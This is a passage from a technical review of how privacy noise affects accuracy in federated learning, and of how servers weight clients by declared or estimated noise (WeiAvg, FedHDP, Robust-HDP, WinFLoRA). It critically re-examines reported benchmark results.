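| FedProx | 75.35 | 72.35 | 64.60 | 81.42 | 72.66 | 57.57 |
| FedBN | 77.30 | 76.70 | 54.15 | 80.19 | 80.22 | 55.70 |
| GPFL | 78.50 | 68.60 | 52.95 | 83.14 | 77.90 | 51.94 |
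| SplitFed | 78.50 | 78.25 | 79.01 | 83.83 | 82.47 | 83.00 |

For most methods, a noise factor of 0.01 has little effect on test accuracy, but a factor of 0.1 reduces it substantially. In a finer sweep between these two values on HAM10000, HarmoFL's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 66.6% and FedAu's from 75.8% to 65.2%, while FedAvg's declined roughly linearly. HarmoFL lost slightly more accuracy than FedAu, although Mao and colleagues call FedAu's strategy the most sensitive to noise in this sweep.

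#### The share of the largest class

The loss of about ten points on HAM10000 is more serious than it looks, because a model that always answers "mole" would score about 66.9% (6,705 of the 10,015 images show ordinary moles). At a noise factor of 0.1, FedAvg and TurboSVM are almost exactly at that level, and HarmoFL and FedAu are slightly below it. Their accuracy therefore gives no evidence that they can still tell lesions apart. The test set has about 2,000 images, so chance alone can move such a score by a point or two, which makes ranking the methods at this noise level mostly meaningless.

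The benchmark also reports the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. On HAM10000 it fell from about 0.93 to 0.80. Whether 0.80 shows that the models still recognised something depends on how the AUC combines the seven classes, which Mao and colleagues do not explain. If it is an average of separate AUCs for each class, 0.80 does show remaining skill, since guessing gives 0.5. But if it pools all pairs of image and class, a model can score about 0.87 by ignoring the image and outputting each class's overall frequency.

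OrganMNIST is a better test than HAM10000 because its largest class makes up less than a fifth of the images, so always guessing that class gives less than 20% accuracy. FedAvg still reached 63% at the highest noise. The noise removed about 30% of its margin over that baseline, compared with the whole margin on HAM10000.

#### Why SplitFed hardly changes

In SplitFed, each client runs only the first layers of the network and sends their output to the server, which runs the rest. Mao and colleagues suggest that this split confines the noise to the clients. A simpler possibility is that their formula adds noise to the client-side layers at most, because it applies to parameters that clients send to the server, and the deeper layers stay on the server.

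The noise may not even reach SplitFed's early layers. Noise there should lower accuracy somewhat, yet SplitFed's accuracy at a noise factor of 0.1 is half a point higher than without noise on HAM10000 and less than a point lower on OrganMNIST. A run without any noise could easily give the same result. The paper does not specify where the network is split or which of SplitFed's messages receive noise. The clients also send the outputs of their layers, which can reveal information about the images, and the formula does not cover these outputs. SplitFed's result therefore doesn't show that it tolerates privacy noise better than FedAvg.

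#### Differences between the other methods

FedProx penalises a client for moving away from the global model it received. If that model is noisy, the penalty also slows the removal of the noise. This would explain why a factor of 0.01 lowered FedProx's accuracy on OrganMNIST by 8.8 points and FedAvg's by only 1.7.

HarmoFL perturbs the weights during training so that the model settles in a flat region, where the trace of the Hessian is small. According to the curvature formula, it should tolerate noise better. At the highest noise on OrganMNIST, it scored 1.5 points more than FedAvg, but both results have a reported spread of about 1.3 points. PGFed, which has no such mechanism, scored higher than both, at 65.9%.

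All these results are harder to judge without the missing value of σ. If σ were 1, a factor of 0.1 would leave noise of scale 0.045 in the average of five clients every round. At this learning rate, the Adam optimiser moves a parameter by only about 0.007 in one pass over a client's OrganMNIST images. A few local passes could not remove noise as fast as it was added, and 63% accuracy would be surprising, so the actual noise was probably smaller.

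### Curves from digits, text and census records

Shiu and Ling (2026), in *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism*, tested a method called CEPAM, which rounds gradients randomly so that the rounding error itself serves as Gaussian privacy noise. Thirty clients trained a network of 6,422 parameters on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, at ten noise levels from σ = 0.0005 to 0.139. Accuracy fell as the noise rose, but it changed little below about σ = 0.033, which is consistent with a plateau at low noise.

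However, their σ applies to a gradient, which the server multiplies by the learning rate of 0.1 and averages over 30 clients. A σ of 0.033 therefore adds noise of only about 0.0006 to each parameter per round. The private language model of McMahan and colleagues lost almost no accuracy with five times that much noise.

Ma and colleagues (2019), also using MNIST, found that the effect of noise depended heavily on the type of network. They added noise to the local parameters over 300 rounds and averaged 20 runs. A convolutional network failed at the highest noise level, while a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without convolutions, was barely affected. They attribute this difference to automatic filtering of bad parameters in the perceptron, but they do not test this explanation. Their noise level is also hard to interpret because, if read literally, the Laplace noise at which the convolutional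 network failed (λ = 10) has a standard deviation of 14 on every parameter.

Hu and colleagues (2020) added noise inside the gradient steps while training a neural network on census records. With σ = 0.01, test accuracy quickly dropped below that of the untrained network, then recovered as training continued, whereas their logistic regression got worse with long training. Stopping the neural network run early would have made the noise look more harmful than it was.

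### Which parts of a network are most sensitive

The same noise scale disturbs some layers far more than others, depending on the size of their weights. A neuron computes a weighted sum $w^\top a$ of its inputs $a$. Noise on the weights changes this sum by an amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|a\|$. If the weights have a typical size $s$ and are not specially aligned with the inputs, the sum is typically about $s\|a\|$. The noise-to-signal ratio is therefore about $\sigma/s$.

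Neurons with many inputs need small weights to keep their sums from growing. A common rule sets the typical size of starting weights to $s=\sqrt{2/n_{\text{in}}}$ for a neuron with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs. In ResNet18, a neuron has 147 inputs in the first layer and 4,608 in the last convolutional layers, so typical starting weights are 0.117 and 0.021. Noise of scale 0.01 is then 9% of the signal in the first layer and 48% in the last ones. These ratios are only a rough guide because training changes them, particularly by aligning weights with the inputs.

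The position of a layer matters too. An error in an early layer passes through everything after it and can grow or shrink on the way, while an error in the last layer goes straight into the class scores. Which layer affects accuracy most is therefore a question for experiment. The simplest test adds noise of the same scale to one layer of a trained model at a time and measures the accuracy after each. Repeating it with noise proportional to each layer's weights would separate the effect of weight size from that of position. (The results could also guide how to divide noise between layers.)

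Model size has a similar double effect. In *The Paradox of Noise*, Jafarigol and Trafalis (2023) trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 2.4, 22.8 and 43.4 million parameters. When they trained on one machine, noise of scale 0.1 on the weights prevented effective learning. The smallest network was the most stable, and the two larger ones were among the most sensitive. More parameters add more curvatures to the trace, but the larger networks also had wider layers. Their fully connected layers took up to 4,096 and 8,192 inputs, compared with 2,048 in the smallest, so their weights would have been smaller. The experiment can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of smaller weights.

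### Noise in batch-normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each channel, or internal feature, before passing it on:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v+c}}+\beta.$$

During training, the layer computes the mean μ and variance $v$ from the current batch. At test time, it uses running averages of them stored during training. The constant $c$, usually 0.00001, only prevents division by zero.

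Clients often upload the running averages together with the weights. If they add noise to everything they upload, a stored variance can become negative. Its square root is then undefined, and the resulting "not a number" value usually spreads through the rest of the network and ruins every prediction.

This can happen at noise scales that do little damage to ordinary weights. Suppose five clients each add noise of scale 0.1, so the noise in the average has scale 0.045. A channel with a true variance of 0.1 then has a 1.3% chance of ending up with a negative variance. In a layer with 64 such channels, the chance of at least one negative variance is about 56%. Noise can also do harm when the variance stays positive. If it reduces a variance from 0.1 to 0.001, the channel's output becomes ten times too large.

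The fault may not show during training, because clients use each batch's statistics and gradually overwrite the stored ones. With PyTorch's default settings, each batch replaces a tenth of the old value, so 13 batches reduce the influence of the noise to about 25%. If the server tests the new global model immediately after averaging, the noise has its full effect, so test accuracy can collapse while the training loss looks normal.

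Whether noise makes the variances negative can depend on a single line of code. In PyTorch, `parameters()` returns the weights, γ and β, while `state_dict()` also includes the running averages. Two studies that report noise "on the model parameters" may therefore have added it to different values. FedAvg's gradual decline in accuracy on OrganMNIST suggests that negative variances did not have a large effect there.

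A server can set negative variances to a small positive number without weakening privacy. Clients can't simply send the statistics without noise, since they are computed from private images. Clients could instead keep them, as in FedBN, which shares all layers except batch normalisation. But in the MobenFL runs, FedBN did much worse than FedAvg at high noise. Mao and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts statistics specific to each client. Since FedBN never sends these statistics, the disruption would have to be indirect, with noisy weights changing the activations so that the stored averages no longer match them. FedAvg has the same problem, so this alone does not explain FedBN's lower score. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that uses only the current example, such as group normalisation, removes the stored statistics.

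### Reports that noise improves accuracy

Some experiments find higher accuracy with noise than without. The most common explanation is regularisation, meaning that the noise discourages the model from fitting accidental details of its training data. This explanation applies best to noise that is present when the gradient is computed but absent when the model is used.

Jafarigol and Trafalis tested this kind of noise by inserting layers that add Gaussian noise to the activations, the intermediate values inside the network, during training. Training computes the gradients with this noise present, so the network learns features that still work when their values vary a little. When they trained on one machine, noise of scale 0.1 raised test accuracy from 0.82 to 0.83 in the two larger networks and from 0.79 to 0.80 in the smallest.

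In federated runs with three clients and 20 rounds, the smallest network's test accuracy rose from 0.78 at σ = 0.1 to 0.86 at σ = 0.9, while the larger networks stayed between 0.85 and 0.87. Regularisation is a plausible reason, because the smallest network had fitted its training images almost perfectly when trained on one machine without noise. However, the reported federated results don't include a run with σ = 0, so they can't show that adding noise gives higher accuracy than adding none.

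These clients add no noise to the parameters they send. The results are therefore not evidence that a model can stay accurate with upload noise of scale 0.9, and the same paper's test with noisy weights suggests that it cannot. Noise inside the network also doesn't provide a known level of privacy unless the sensitivity is bounded.

Upload noise can have a regularising effect. Clients begin the next round from a displaced model, so on average their first gradients are those of a smoothed loss, approximately $F+\frac12\sigma^2\mathrm{tr}\,H$. This pulls the model towards flatter regions. But the model under test still contains the noise, so the second term also raises its expected loss. The noise can improve test accuracy overall only if the flatter region raises accuracy by more than the remaining noise lowers it, which is most likely when the noise is very small.

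Shiu and Ling report an apparent accuracy gain from adding noise. After 80 rounds on MNIST, training without noise reached 93.24 ± 0.31%, and CEPAM with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01 reached 94.11 ± 0.49%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from ten runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But plain Gaussian noise with the same σ reached 93.46 ± 0.70%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result without noise.

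CEPAM's error should have the same distribution as the plain Gaussian noise, so noise alone should affect both methods equally. However, the reported signal-to-noise ratios are 24.5 decibels for the plain noise and 8.2 for CEPAM, a 43-fold difference in power. CEPAM also clips the gradients, which can stabilise training at a high fixed learning rate, and there is no mention of clipping in the description of the noiseless baseline. A noiseless run with the same clipping would show whether the gain comes from the noise.

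Noise can narrow the gap between training and test accuracy (the generalisation gap) simply by lowering training accuracy, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that a model is better. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) studies how the gap changes with privacy noise when some clients may send arbitrary updates. It reports training and test accuracy separately for each noise multiplier, so readers can see whether a smaller gap came with higher test accuracy.

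### Why noise settings from different studies do not share an axis

Published noise settings can refer to noise on a parameter, a gradient, an activation or a sum of updates, so the table converts some of the settings above into the noise that enters each parameter of the average in each round.

| Study | Printed setting | Where the noise enters | Clients per round | Noise per parameter of the average |
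|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | factor 0.1 | uploaded parameters | 5 | 0.045 times an unstated σ |
| Shiu and Ling | σ = 0.01 | clipped gradient, learning rate 0.1 | 30 | 0.00018 |
| Hu and colleagues | σ = 0.01 | each of 20 local gradient steps | 10 | about 0.014 times the learning rate |
| Jafarigol and Trafalis | σ = 0.9 | activations during training | 3 | none added |
| McMahan and colleagues | z = 1 | sum of updates clipped to 15 | 5,000 | 0.003 |

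The largest printed noise-scale setting, 0.9, adds no noise to the uploads. Calculating σ from the noise multiplier $z$ also requires the clipping norm and the number of clients.

Privacy parameters are further removed from the noise. In the version of FedAvg that *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* analyses, a client with $n_k$ records uses noise of scale

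$$\sigma_k=\frac{2c\,\eta\sqrt{TJ}}{\mu\,n_k}$$

in each local step, where $c$ is the clipping bound, $T$ the number of rounds, $J$ the number of local steps and μ the privacy level. Take μ = 1, $c=1$, η = 0.1 and $J=10$. A client with 1,000 records that trains for 10 rounds needs σ = 0.002. With 100 records and 1,000 rounds it needs σ = 0.2, a hundred times as much for the same stated privacy.

Even within one experiment, the accuracy curve has a different shape when plotted against ε instead of σ. In Shiu and Ling's settings, raising ε from 0.5 to 1 reduces the noise by a factor of 1.6, while raising it from 4.5 to 5 reduces it by a factor of 9.5. They use δ = 0.015, which is 30 times $1/n$ for clients with 2,000 training images each, so their ε values give a weaker privacy guarantee than the same values with a conventional δ.

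Accuracy also depends on the type of noise. In *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025), Laplace noise gave higher accuracy than Gaussian noise at every ε, and an adaptive Gaussian method usually did worst. Calibration may be one reason, because for the same sensitivity and δ = $10^{-5}$, the simple formulas give Gaussian noise a standard deviation about 3.4 times that of Laplace noise. But Laplace noise requires sensitivity measured as a sum of absolute changes, which in a model with $d$ parameters can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean sensitivity used for Gaussian noise. If both methods used the same sensitivity value, their privacy guarantees would not be comparable.

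A freely chosen σ, like the one in *Adaptive Federated Few-Shot Rare-Disease Diagnosis with Energy-Aware Secure Aggregation*, is fine for studying robustness but should not be plotted as a measure of privacy.

A study's accuracy curve can be compared with others only if the study states what receives the noise, including any batch-normalisation statistics, and whether the reported noise scale is a standard deviation. To calculate the resulting noise in the global model, readers also need the aggregation weights, the number of clients per round, the learning rate and the number of local steps. They need the clipping norm and the number of parameters $d$ to compare the noise with the updates, and the number of rounds to see how long it could accumulate. A study that makes a privacy claim must also report ε, δ, how clients were sampled, and whether the guarantee covers a record or a whole client.

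The noiseless baseline should use the same clipping and training settings as the noisy runs. In the MobenFL experiments, changing only the batch size from 16 to 256 lowered FedAvg's accuracy on HAM10000 from 78.75% to 75.00%, a drop more than a third as large as the one caused by the highest noise. When classes are uneven in size, reporting the largest class's share and the accuracy averaged over classes would show when a model has stopped distinguishing between classes.

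Judging an accuracy difference of a point or less requires several random seeds and a clear definition of the "±". If ± 0.70 is a 95% confidence interval from ten runs, single runs have a standard deviation of about 1 point. That standard deviation would be 2.2 points if ± 0.70 were instead a standard error, and a gain of 0.9 points could then easily arise by chance.

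## Setting weights from declared or estimated noise

Inverse-variance weighting requires every client's noise variance, which the server usually does not have. The server can request clients' privacy settings or estimate the noise from the updates they upload. When clients hold similar data, weights based on such estimates can come very close to the best weights.

### Weights proportional to ε

DP-FedAvg protects every client equally, so the client with the strictest requirement determines the noise for all, as Xu, Hu and Kotevska (2025), in *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, point out. Liu, Lou and colleagues, in *Projected Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, instead let each client choose its own ε and add its own noise. The simpler of their two rules, WeiAvg, sets

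$$w_k=\frac{\varepsilon_k}{\sum_j\varepsilon_j}.$$

The other rule, projected federated averaging (PFA), uses the same weights and also filters the noisier updates. It splits the clients into a "public" group with large ε and a "private" group with small ε. The server computes the few directions that explain most of the variation in the public updates, then projects each private update onto those directions before averaging. Projecting onto $m$ directions reduces the length of the noise from about $\sigma\sqrt d$ to $\sigma\sqrt m$. For a network with 28,938 parameters and a single direction, this is a reduction by a factor of 170. The projection also removes any useful part of a private update that lies outside the chosen directions, and if the public updates are themselves noisy, those directions may be mostly noise. In a variant called PFA+, private clients upload only the projected update,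 which cuts the amount of data they upload by over 99%.

If clients differ only in ε, the noise scale is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and weights proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ minimise the noise. WeiAvg's weights are proportional to ε, so they leave more noise than necessary even when every client is honest. For two clients with ε = 1 and ε = 0.5, WeiAvg leaves only 11% more variance than the best weights.

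Batch size causes a much larger error when clients add noise at every gradient step. By the privacy theorem of Malekmohammadi and colleagues, a sufficient noise multiplier at small ε is proportional to the fraction of data in each batch times the square root of the total number of steps, divided by ε. Inserting this into the earlier formula for the noise in an uploaded update gives

$$\sigma_k\propto\frac{\eta\,c\,E\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{B_k\,\varepsilon_k}.$$

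The dataset size cancels, and the best weights are proportional to $(B_k\varepsilon_k)^2$. This is approximate because exact privacy accounting gives a somewhat different dependence on batch size.

Suppose one client has ε = 1 and batches of 16, and another has ε = 0.5 and batches of 128. WeiAvg gives the first client twice the weight of the second, but the second should have 16 times the weight of the first according to the approximation. The resulting variance is 7.7 times the minimum with WeiAvg, compared with 4.5 times the minimum with equal weights.

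Honest clients could avoid the problem by declaring $\sigma_k$ itself. A client knows its clipping bound, batch size, learning rate and noise multiplier, so it can calculate the noise scale of its update. The privacy guarantee does not depend on keeping that number secret.

### What a false declaration gains

A client that adds its own noise can declare a large ε and still add the noise that a small ε requires, so it loses no privacy by lying. If 20 equally noisy clients all have ε = 0.5 and one declares 5, WeiAvg raises that client's weight from 5% to 34%, which makes the variance of the averaged noise 2.8 times as large. Malekmohammadi and colleagues list possible motives: sabotage, more influence on the model, or a higher payment from a server that pays for less protected data. Under PFA, a false declaration can also move a client into the public group, where its noise affects the directions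 onto which the server projects the private updates.

Other declared values have similar weaknesses. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each client reports its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, on local validation data. The server divides the smoothed score by the smoothed length of the client's update and makes the reference weights proportional to the exponential of the result. A client can exaggerate its score, and even an honest score needs its own privacy protection because it is computed from private data.

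The exponential also makes the weights depend on the overall scale of the updates. If two clients each score 0.8 and their updates have lengths 10 and 20, the first gets 4% more weight than the second. If the lengths are 0.1 and 0.2, the first gets 55 times as much weight as the second, although one update is twice as long as the other in both cases.

### FedHDP and groups by privacy level

Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami (2021), in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, avoid the incentive to lie by having the server add the noise. Their method, FedHDP, groups clients by the privacy level they request. The server clips and averages the updates within each group, adds the noise that level requires, and then combines the group averages. A client that asks for weaker privacy therefore gets less protection. However, clients must trust the server with their unprotected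 updates.

With two groups of $N_1$ and $N_2$ clients in a round, the second having the stricter privacy level, the combined update is

$$\frac{N_1\tilde\Delta_1+rN_2\tilde\Delta_2}{N_1+rN_2}.$$

Here $\tilde\Delta_1$ and $\tilde\Delta_2$ are the noisy group averages, and $r$ is the weight of a strict client relative to a less strict one. For linear regression with known variances, Aldaghri and colleagues prove that the best ratio is

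$$r^*=\frac{v_1}{v_2},\qquad v_i=\sigma_c^2+N_i\gamma_i^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the total variance of an update from group $i$, $\sigma_c^2$ is the part of it that remains without privacy noise, and $\gamma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise on the group's average. This is inverse-variance weighting with both sources of error included. The factor $N_i$ converts the noise on a group average into an equivalent amount per client. Because the server adds noise once per group, a client in a large group has less noise to its share than a client in a small group with the same ε.

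For neural networks, they choose $r$ by trial on validation data and assume that this tuning does not weaken privacy, though they acknowledge not having investigated this. One experiment used a dataset they call FMNIST, which probably means federated MNIST here rather than the more usual Fashion-MNIST, because its 3,383 clients match the number in a standard collection of handwritten digits grouped by writer. A random 5% of clients gave up privacy protection, and the rest had client-level privacy with ε = 0.6. FedHDP with $r=0.01$ reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 77.6% when every client had the same protection and 75.9% when 5% opted out but all clients kept equal weight. Without any noise, accuracy was 89.7%.

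With equal weights, the opt-outs brought no gain because the noise in the combined update stayed the same. Each round had about 100 clients, of whom about 95 were private. If $S$ is the clipping norm and $z$ the noise multiplier, the private group's average carries noise of scale $zS/95$. Giving that group 95% of the weight reduces the scale to $zS/100$, the same as if all 100 clients were private. With $r=0.01$, the five or so clients that opted out get 84% of the weight, and the noise falls to about a sixth of that level.

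The improved model therefore comes mostly from about 170 people who gave up protection, though the private clients benefit from it too. FedHDP also trains, for each client, a personal model that stays close to the global one. The accuracy of private clients' personal models rose from 90.0% to 93.8%.

The gain was much smaller on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where the experiment had 3,400 clients and a weaker privacy guarantee of ε = 4.1. FedHDP reached 76.5% accuracy with $r=0.1$, compared with 75.4% with equal protection. With $r=0.01$ it reached only 74.9%, so a ratio that works well on one dataset can be too small on another.

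### How Robust-HDP estimates the noise

Malekmohammadi and colleagues designed Robust-HDP for cases where clients do not trust the server and the server does not know their privacy settings.

1. Every client uploads its noisy update $\tilde\Delta_k$, without its ε or its noise scale.
2. The server puts the updates side by side as the columns of a matrix $M$, which has $d$ rows and one column per client.
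3. It splits the matrix into $M=L+S$, where $L$ represents what the updates have in common and $S$ the noise. (This $S$ is a matrix, unrelated to the clipping norm.)
4. It takes the squared length of column $k$ of $S$ as the estimate $\hat\sigma_k^2$ of that client's total noise variance.
5. It averages the original updates with weights proportional to $1/\hat\sigma_k^2$.

Step 3 uses robust principal component analysis, which splits $M$ into a sum $L + S$ by minimising the sum of the singular values of $L$ plus a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. The first term favours a low-rank $L$, meaning one whose columns are combinations of only a few directions. The second favours an $S$ in which most entries are zero or close to zero. The algorithm alternates between shrinking the singular values of $L$ and the entries of $S$ until $L + S$ matches $M$.

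Removing the common part matters most for clients with little noise. Suppose two clients have the same underlying update of length 1, with noise of length 0.1 and 0.2. The squared lengths of their uploads are about 1.01 and 1.04, so weights based on these lengths would be nearly equal. The squared lengths of the noise alone are 0.01 and 0.04, which give weights in the correct ratio of four to one.

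The variance is easier to estimate when the model has many parameters. With $d$ independent errors of the same scale, the relative error of the estimated variance is about $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 0.8% for 28,938 parameters, if the split is right. The server needs only the ratios between clients' variances, so if the split captures the same fraction of every client's noise, that fraction cancels when the weights are normalised.

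#### When the split works

The noiseless updates must lie close to a few common directions, which is plausible when clients have similar data. (The next section covers clients with very different data.) The noise must also be concentrated in a few columns, so that $S$ is roughly sparse. This happens when clients differ widely in ε or batch size. If all clients are equally noisy, the second condition fails, but equal weights are then the best choice.

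The mathematical guarantee is weak for small federations. Malekmohammadi and colleagues cite a theorem under which the split succeeds if the rank of $L$ is at most a constant times $K/(\ln d)^2$. For 20 clients and 28,938 parameters, that fraction is 0.19, so the constant must be above about 5 for the theorem to cover even a rank of 1, where all updates share a single direction. The theorem also assumes that the large entries of $S$ lie at random positions, whereas privacy noise fills whole columns. The evidence for Robust-HDP is therefore its experimental results.

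For large models, splitting the full matrix is slow and less precise. The server can instead split blocks of 200,000 rows separately and average the estimates. On ResNet18, which has about 11.2 million parameters, a single block containing 1.8% of the rows gave weights close to the best ones. One block is enough because privacy noise has the same scale on every parameter. A hardware fault that affected only a later layer would not show up in the first block.

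### How much Robust-HDP improves accuracy

In the main experiments, 20 clients with equal amounts of data trained for 200 rounds, with one local pass per round. Batch sizes were chosen at random from 16, 32, 64 and 128. The table shows results on Fashion-MNIST for one distribution of privacy levels, in which about 30% of clients have ε near 0.2, 50% near 0.5 and 20% near 1. The noise column gives the noise variance per parameter that remains after averaging in the first round, divided by the square of the learning rate.

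| Rule | Remaining noise | Tuned learning rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, from exact variances | 7.60 | – | – |
| Robust-HDP | 7.62 | 0.001 | 71.30% |
| PFA | not calculated | 0.005 | 71.08% |
| WeiAvg | 28.29 | 0.0005 | 64.15% |
| Weights by dataset size | 70.71 | 0.0005 | 62.46% |
| Strictest ε for everyone | 1,868.45 | 0.0001 | 28.66% |

Robust-HDP came within 0.3% of the minimum variance without knowing any client's settings. Its accuracy was seven points higher than WeiAvg's but only 0.2 points higher than PFA's. FedAvg without noise reached 90.28%, so even Robust-HDP's nearly optimal weights recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that WeiAvg lost to noise.

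The learning rates help explain the gain. Multiplying the remaining noise by the squared learning rate gives a noise scale of about 0.0028 per parameter for Robust-HDP and 0.0027 for WeiAvg. The two models therefore received almost the same noise per round, even though Robust-HDP took steps twice as large. Its better weights allowed it to learn faster within a fixed number of rounds.

Across four image datasets and nine distributions of privacy levels, Robust-HDP had the highest accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons. Some of the differences were too small to mean much. In repeated runs on MNIST, the methods' accuracies had standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points.

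Less noise did not always mean higher accuracy. When ε varied evenly between 0.2 and 5 on Fashion-MNIST, WeiAvg left 13 times as much noise variance as Robust-HDP but was more accurate, at 75.9% against 75.0%. One possible reason is that inverse-variance weights concentrate on a few clients, so the model makes less use of the others' images. Once the noise is low, this may lower accuracy more than a further reduction in noise raises it.

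Dividing the same MNIST data among more clients made both Robust-HDP and WeiAvg less accurate, but the gap between them did not change steadily. With the privacy levels from the table, Robust-HDP led by 3.5 points with 20 clients, 1.7 points with 40 and 9.7 points with 60. Good weights cannot make up for privacy noise when even the least noisy clients are very noisy. On CIFAR-10, Robust-HDP scored 23.6% and WeiAvg 19.9%, while training without noise reached 73.6%.

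When clients had the same ε and batch size but different amounts of data, their noise variances were nearly equal, as the approximate formula predicts. In that setting, weighting by dataset size gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three of five privacy levels, while Robust-HDP did so at only one. Malekmohammadi and colleagues therefore recommend their method, Robust-HDP, when ε or batch size differs between clients.

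#### The test with a false ε

In a test of false reporting, one of the 20 MNIST clients, with a true ε of 0.95, reported false ε values to the server. The other clients' ε values were between 0.2 and 2. WeiAvg and PFA were vulnerable to the false reports, but Robust-HDP was unaffected because it never uses the declared value.

That result covers false declarations but not false updates. As written, the algorithm gives too much weight to any update whose column in the noise matrix $S$ is close to zero. If a client uploaded only zeros, its column would be zero, so its estimated variance would be zero and it would get effectively all the weight. A lower limit on the estimated variance or an upper limit on each weight would prevent this extreme case.

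### WinFLoRA and noisy language-model adapters

In *WinFLoRA*, Kou, Khalil and colleagues (2026) estimate the noise in updates from clients that adapt a large language model together. The clients use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable product $BA$. In the experiments, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so each client trains only a small fraction of the model's parameters. The client adds Gaussian noise to both matrices before uploading them.

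To estimate one client's noise, the server first turns each client's $B$ matrices into one long vector. It leaves out the client in question and calculates the mean of the other vectors and the main directions in which they differ from it. It subtracts this mean from the left-out client's vector, then removes the part that lies along those directions. The remainder $r_k$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\sigma_k^2=\frac{\|r_k\|^2}{D-m},$$

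where $D$ is the length of the vector and $m$ the number of directions removed. The same procedure works for $A$. Leaving the client out matters because a very noisy vector would otherwise determine one of the main directions, and the server would then subtract much of the noise it wants to measure.

The estimate also contains some noise from the other clients. If the server removes every direction in which the others differ, and if the clients would have sent identical vectors without noise, the expected result is

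$$\hat\sigma_k^2\approx\sigma_k^2+\frac1{\sum_{j\ne k}1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

The second term is the variance of the best weighted average of the other clients. It matters little if at least one of them has little noise. But if one client is noiseless and the other nine have noise of scale 0.1, the noiseless client's estimated scale would be 0.033 rather than zero.

#### Why the weights do not minimise the noise

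WinFLoRA weights clients in proportion to $1/\hat\sigma_k$. A client with ten times another's estimated noise scale therefore gets a tenth of its weight, whereas inverse-variance weighting for ordinary parameter noise, which uses $1/\hat\sigma_k^2$, would give it a hundredth.

The product $BA$ moves the best weights even further from this rule. If both matrices have noise of scale σ, the error in entry $(i,j)$ of their product has variance

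$$\sigma^2\big(\|b_i\|^2+\|a_j\|^2\big)+16\,\sigma^4,$$

where $b_i$ is a row of $B$ and $a_j$ a column of $A$. When the noise is large compared with the entries of the adapters, the last term dominates, and the weights that minimise the noise are proportional to $1/\sigma^4$. At σ = 0.1, that term alone gives each entry of the weight change an error with standard deviation 0.04. A gentler rule may still have an advantage when clients hold different data, because it keeps more of them involved in training.

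#### Experiments

Kou and colleagues trained TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and GPT2-Large, with 774 million, to classify texts. They used ten clients with 500 training texts each, an uneven mix of classes, and 20 rounds. Clients could choose among four noise levels, equal to 0, 10, 50 and 100% of a maximum scale of 0.1. (The printed formula divides by this maximum instead of multiplying, which would give scales up to 10 and contradict the stated limit.)

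Each client chose how much noise to add by trial and error, to maximise a score that combines accuracy with a reward for adding noise. Clients that add less noise have more influence on the global model, so the weights also give them an incentive to add less.

The table gives accuracy averaged over all 20 rounds. Plain averaging is FedIT, which averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately. The next column shows the best of the five comparison methods, which include FedIT.

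| Model and dataset | Plain averaging | Best comparison method | WinFLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, AGNews | 24.55% | 53.45% | 75.21% |
| TinyLlama, DBpedia | 42.56% | 55.00% | 62.44% |
| TinyLlama, 20Newsgroups | 31.83% | 31.83% | 42.58% |
| GPT2-Large, AGNews | 65.33% | 65.33% | 79.76% |
| GPT2-Large, DBpedia | 40.00% | 50.98% | 56.04% |
| GPT2-Large, 20Newsgroups | 32.36% | 41.53% | 44.68% |

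AGNews has four classes, so plain averaging with TinyLlama did no better than guessing. FedIT and WinFLoRA had the same average noise, so lower average noise does not explain the 51-point difference. But FedIT also combines the adapters differently, since the product of the averaged $B$ and $A$ matrices is generally not the average of the products $BA$. WinFLoRA improved on the best comparison method by 3 to 22 points.

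Kou and colleagues also compared WinFLoRA with equal weights, letting clients choose their own noise under both methods. On AGNews, accuracy in the last round with TinyLlama was 80.1% for WinFLoRA and about 25% for equal weights. With GPT2-Large, it was 84.3% for WinFLoRA and about 56% for equal weights. Some of this gain may come from clients choosing different noise levels in response to the weights.

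#### Errors in the noise estimates

The estimated noise scales were within 1% of the true ones on average. To test the effect of larger errors, Kou and colleagues replaced each estimate $\hat\sigma$ with $\hat\sigma^\rho$, for ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 96% of its original value on the three datasets. They conclude that ranking the clients correctly by noise is enough.

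This test never changes the ranking, so it doesn't show what happens when random errors make a noisy client appear to have little noise. The size of the losses is also puzzling. At ρ = 1.1, a client with ten times the noise scale of another gets 1/12.6 of its weight instead of 1/10, yet this small change reduced accuracy by at least 4%. Variation between runs may account for part of the loss. Values of ρ above 1 move the weights towards the inverse-variance rule (ρ = 2), but they did not improve accuracy either.

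#### When clients strongly prefer privacy

WinFLoRA became much less accurate when clients valued privacy more. As the average privacy preference rose from 0.3 to 0.7, accuracy on AGNews fell from 83.5% to 30.7% for TinyLlama, which is close to guessing, and from 79.7% to 50.8% for GPT2-Large. TinyLlama clients' average noise rose by only about 40%, from 0.48 to somewhat under 0.7 of the maximum. The average can hide the most important change, a drop in the number of clients that add little or no noise. If those clients all switch to a higher noise level, the server no longer has good updates to favour.

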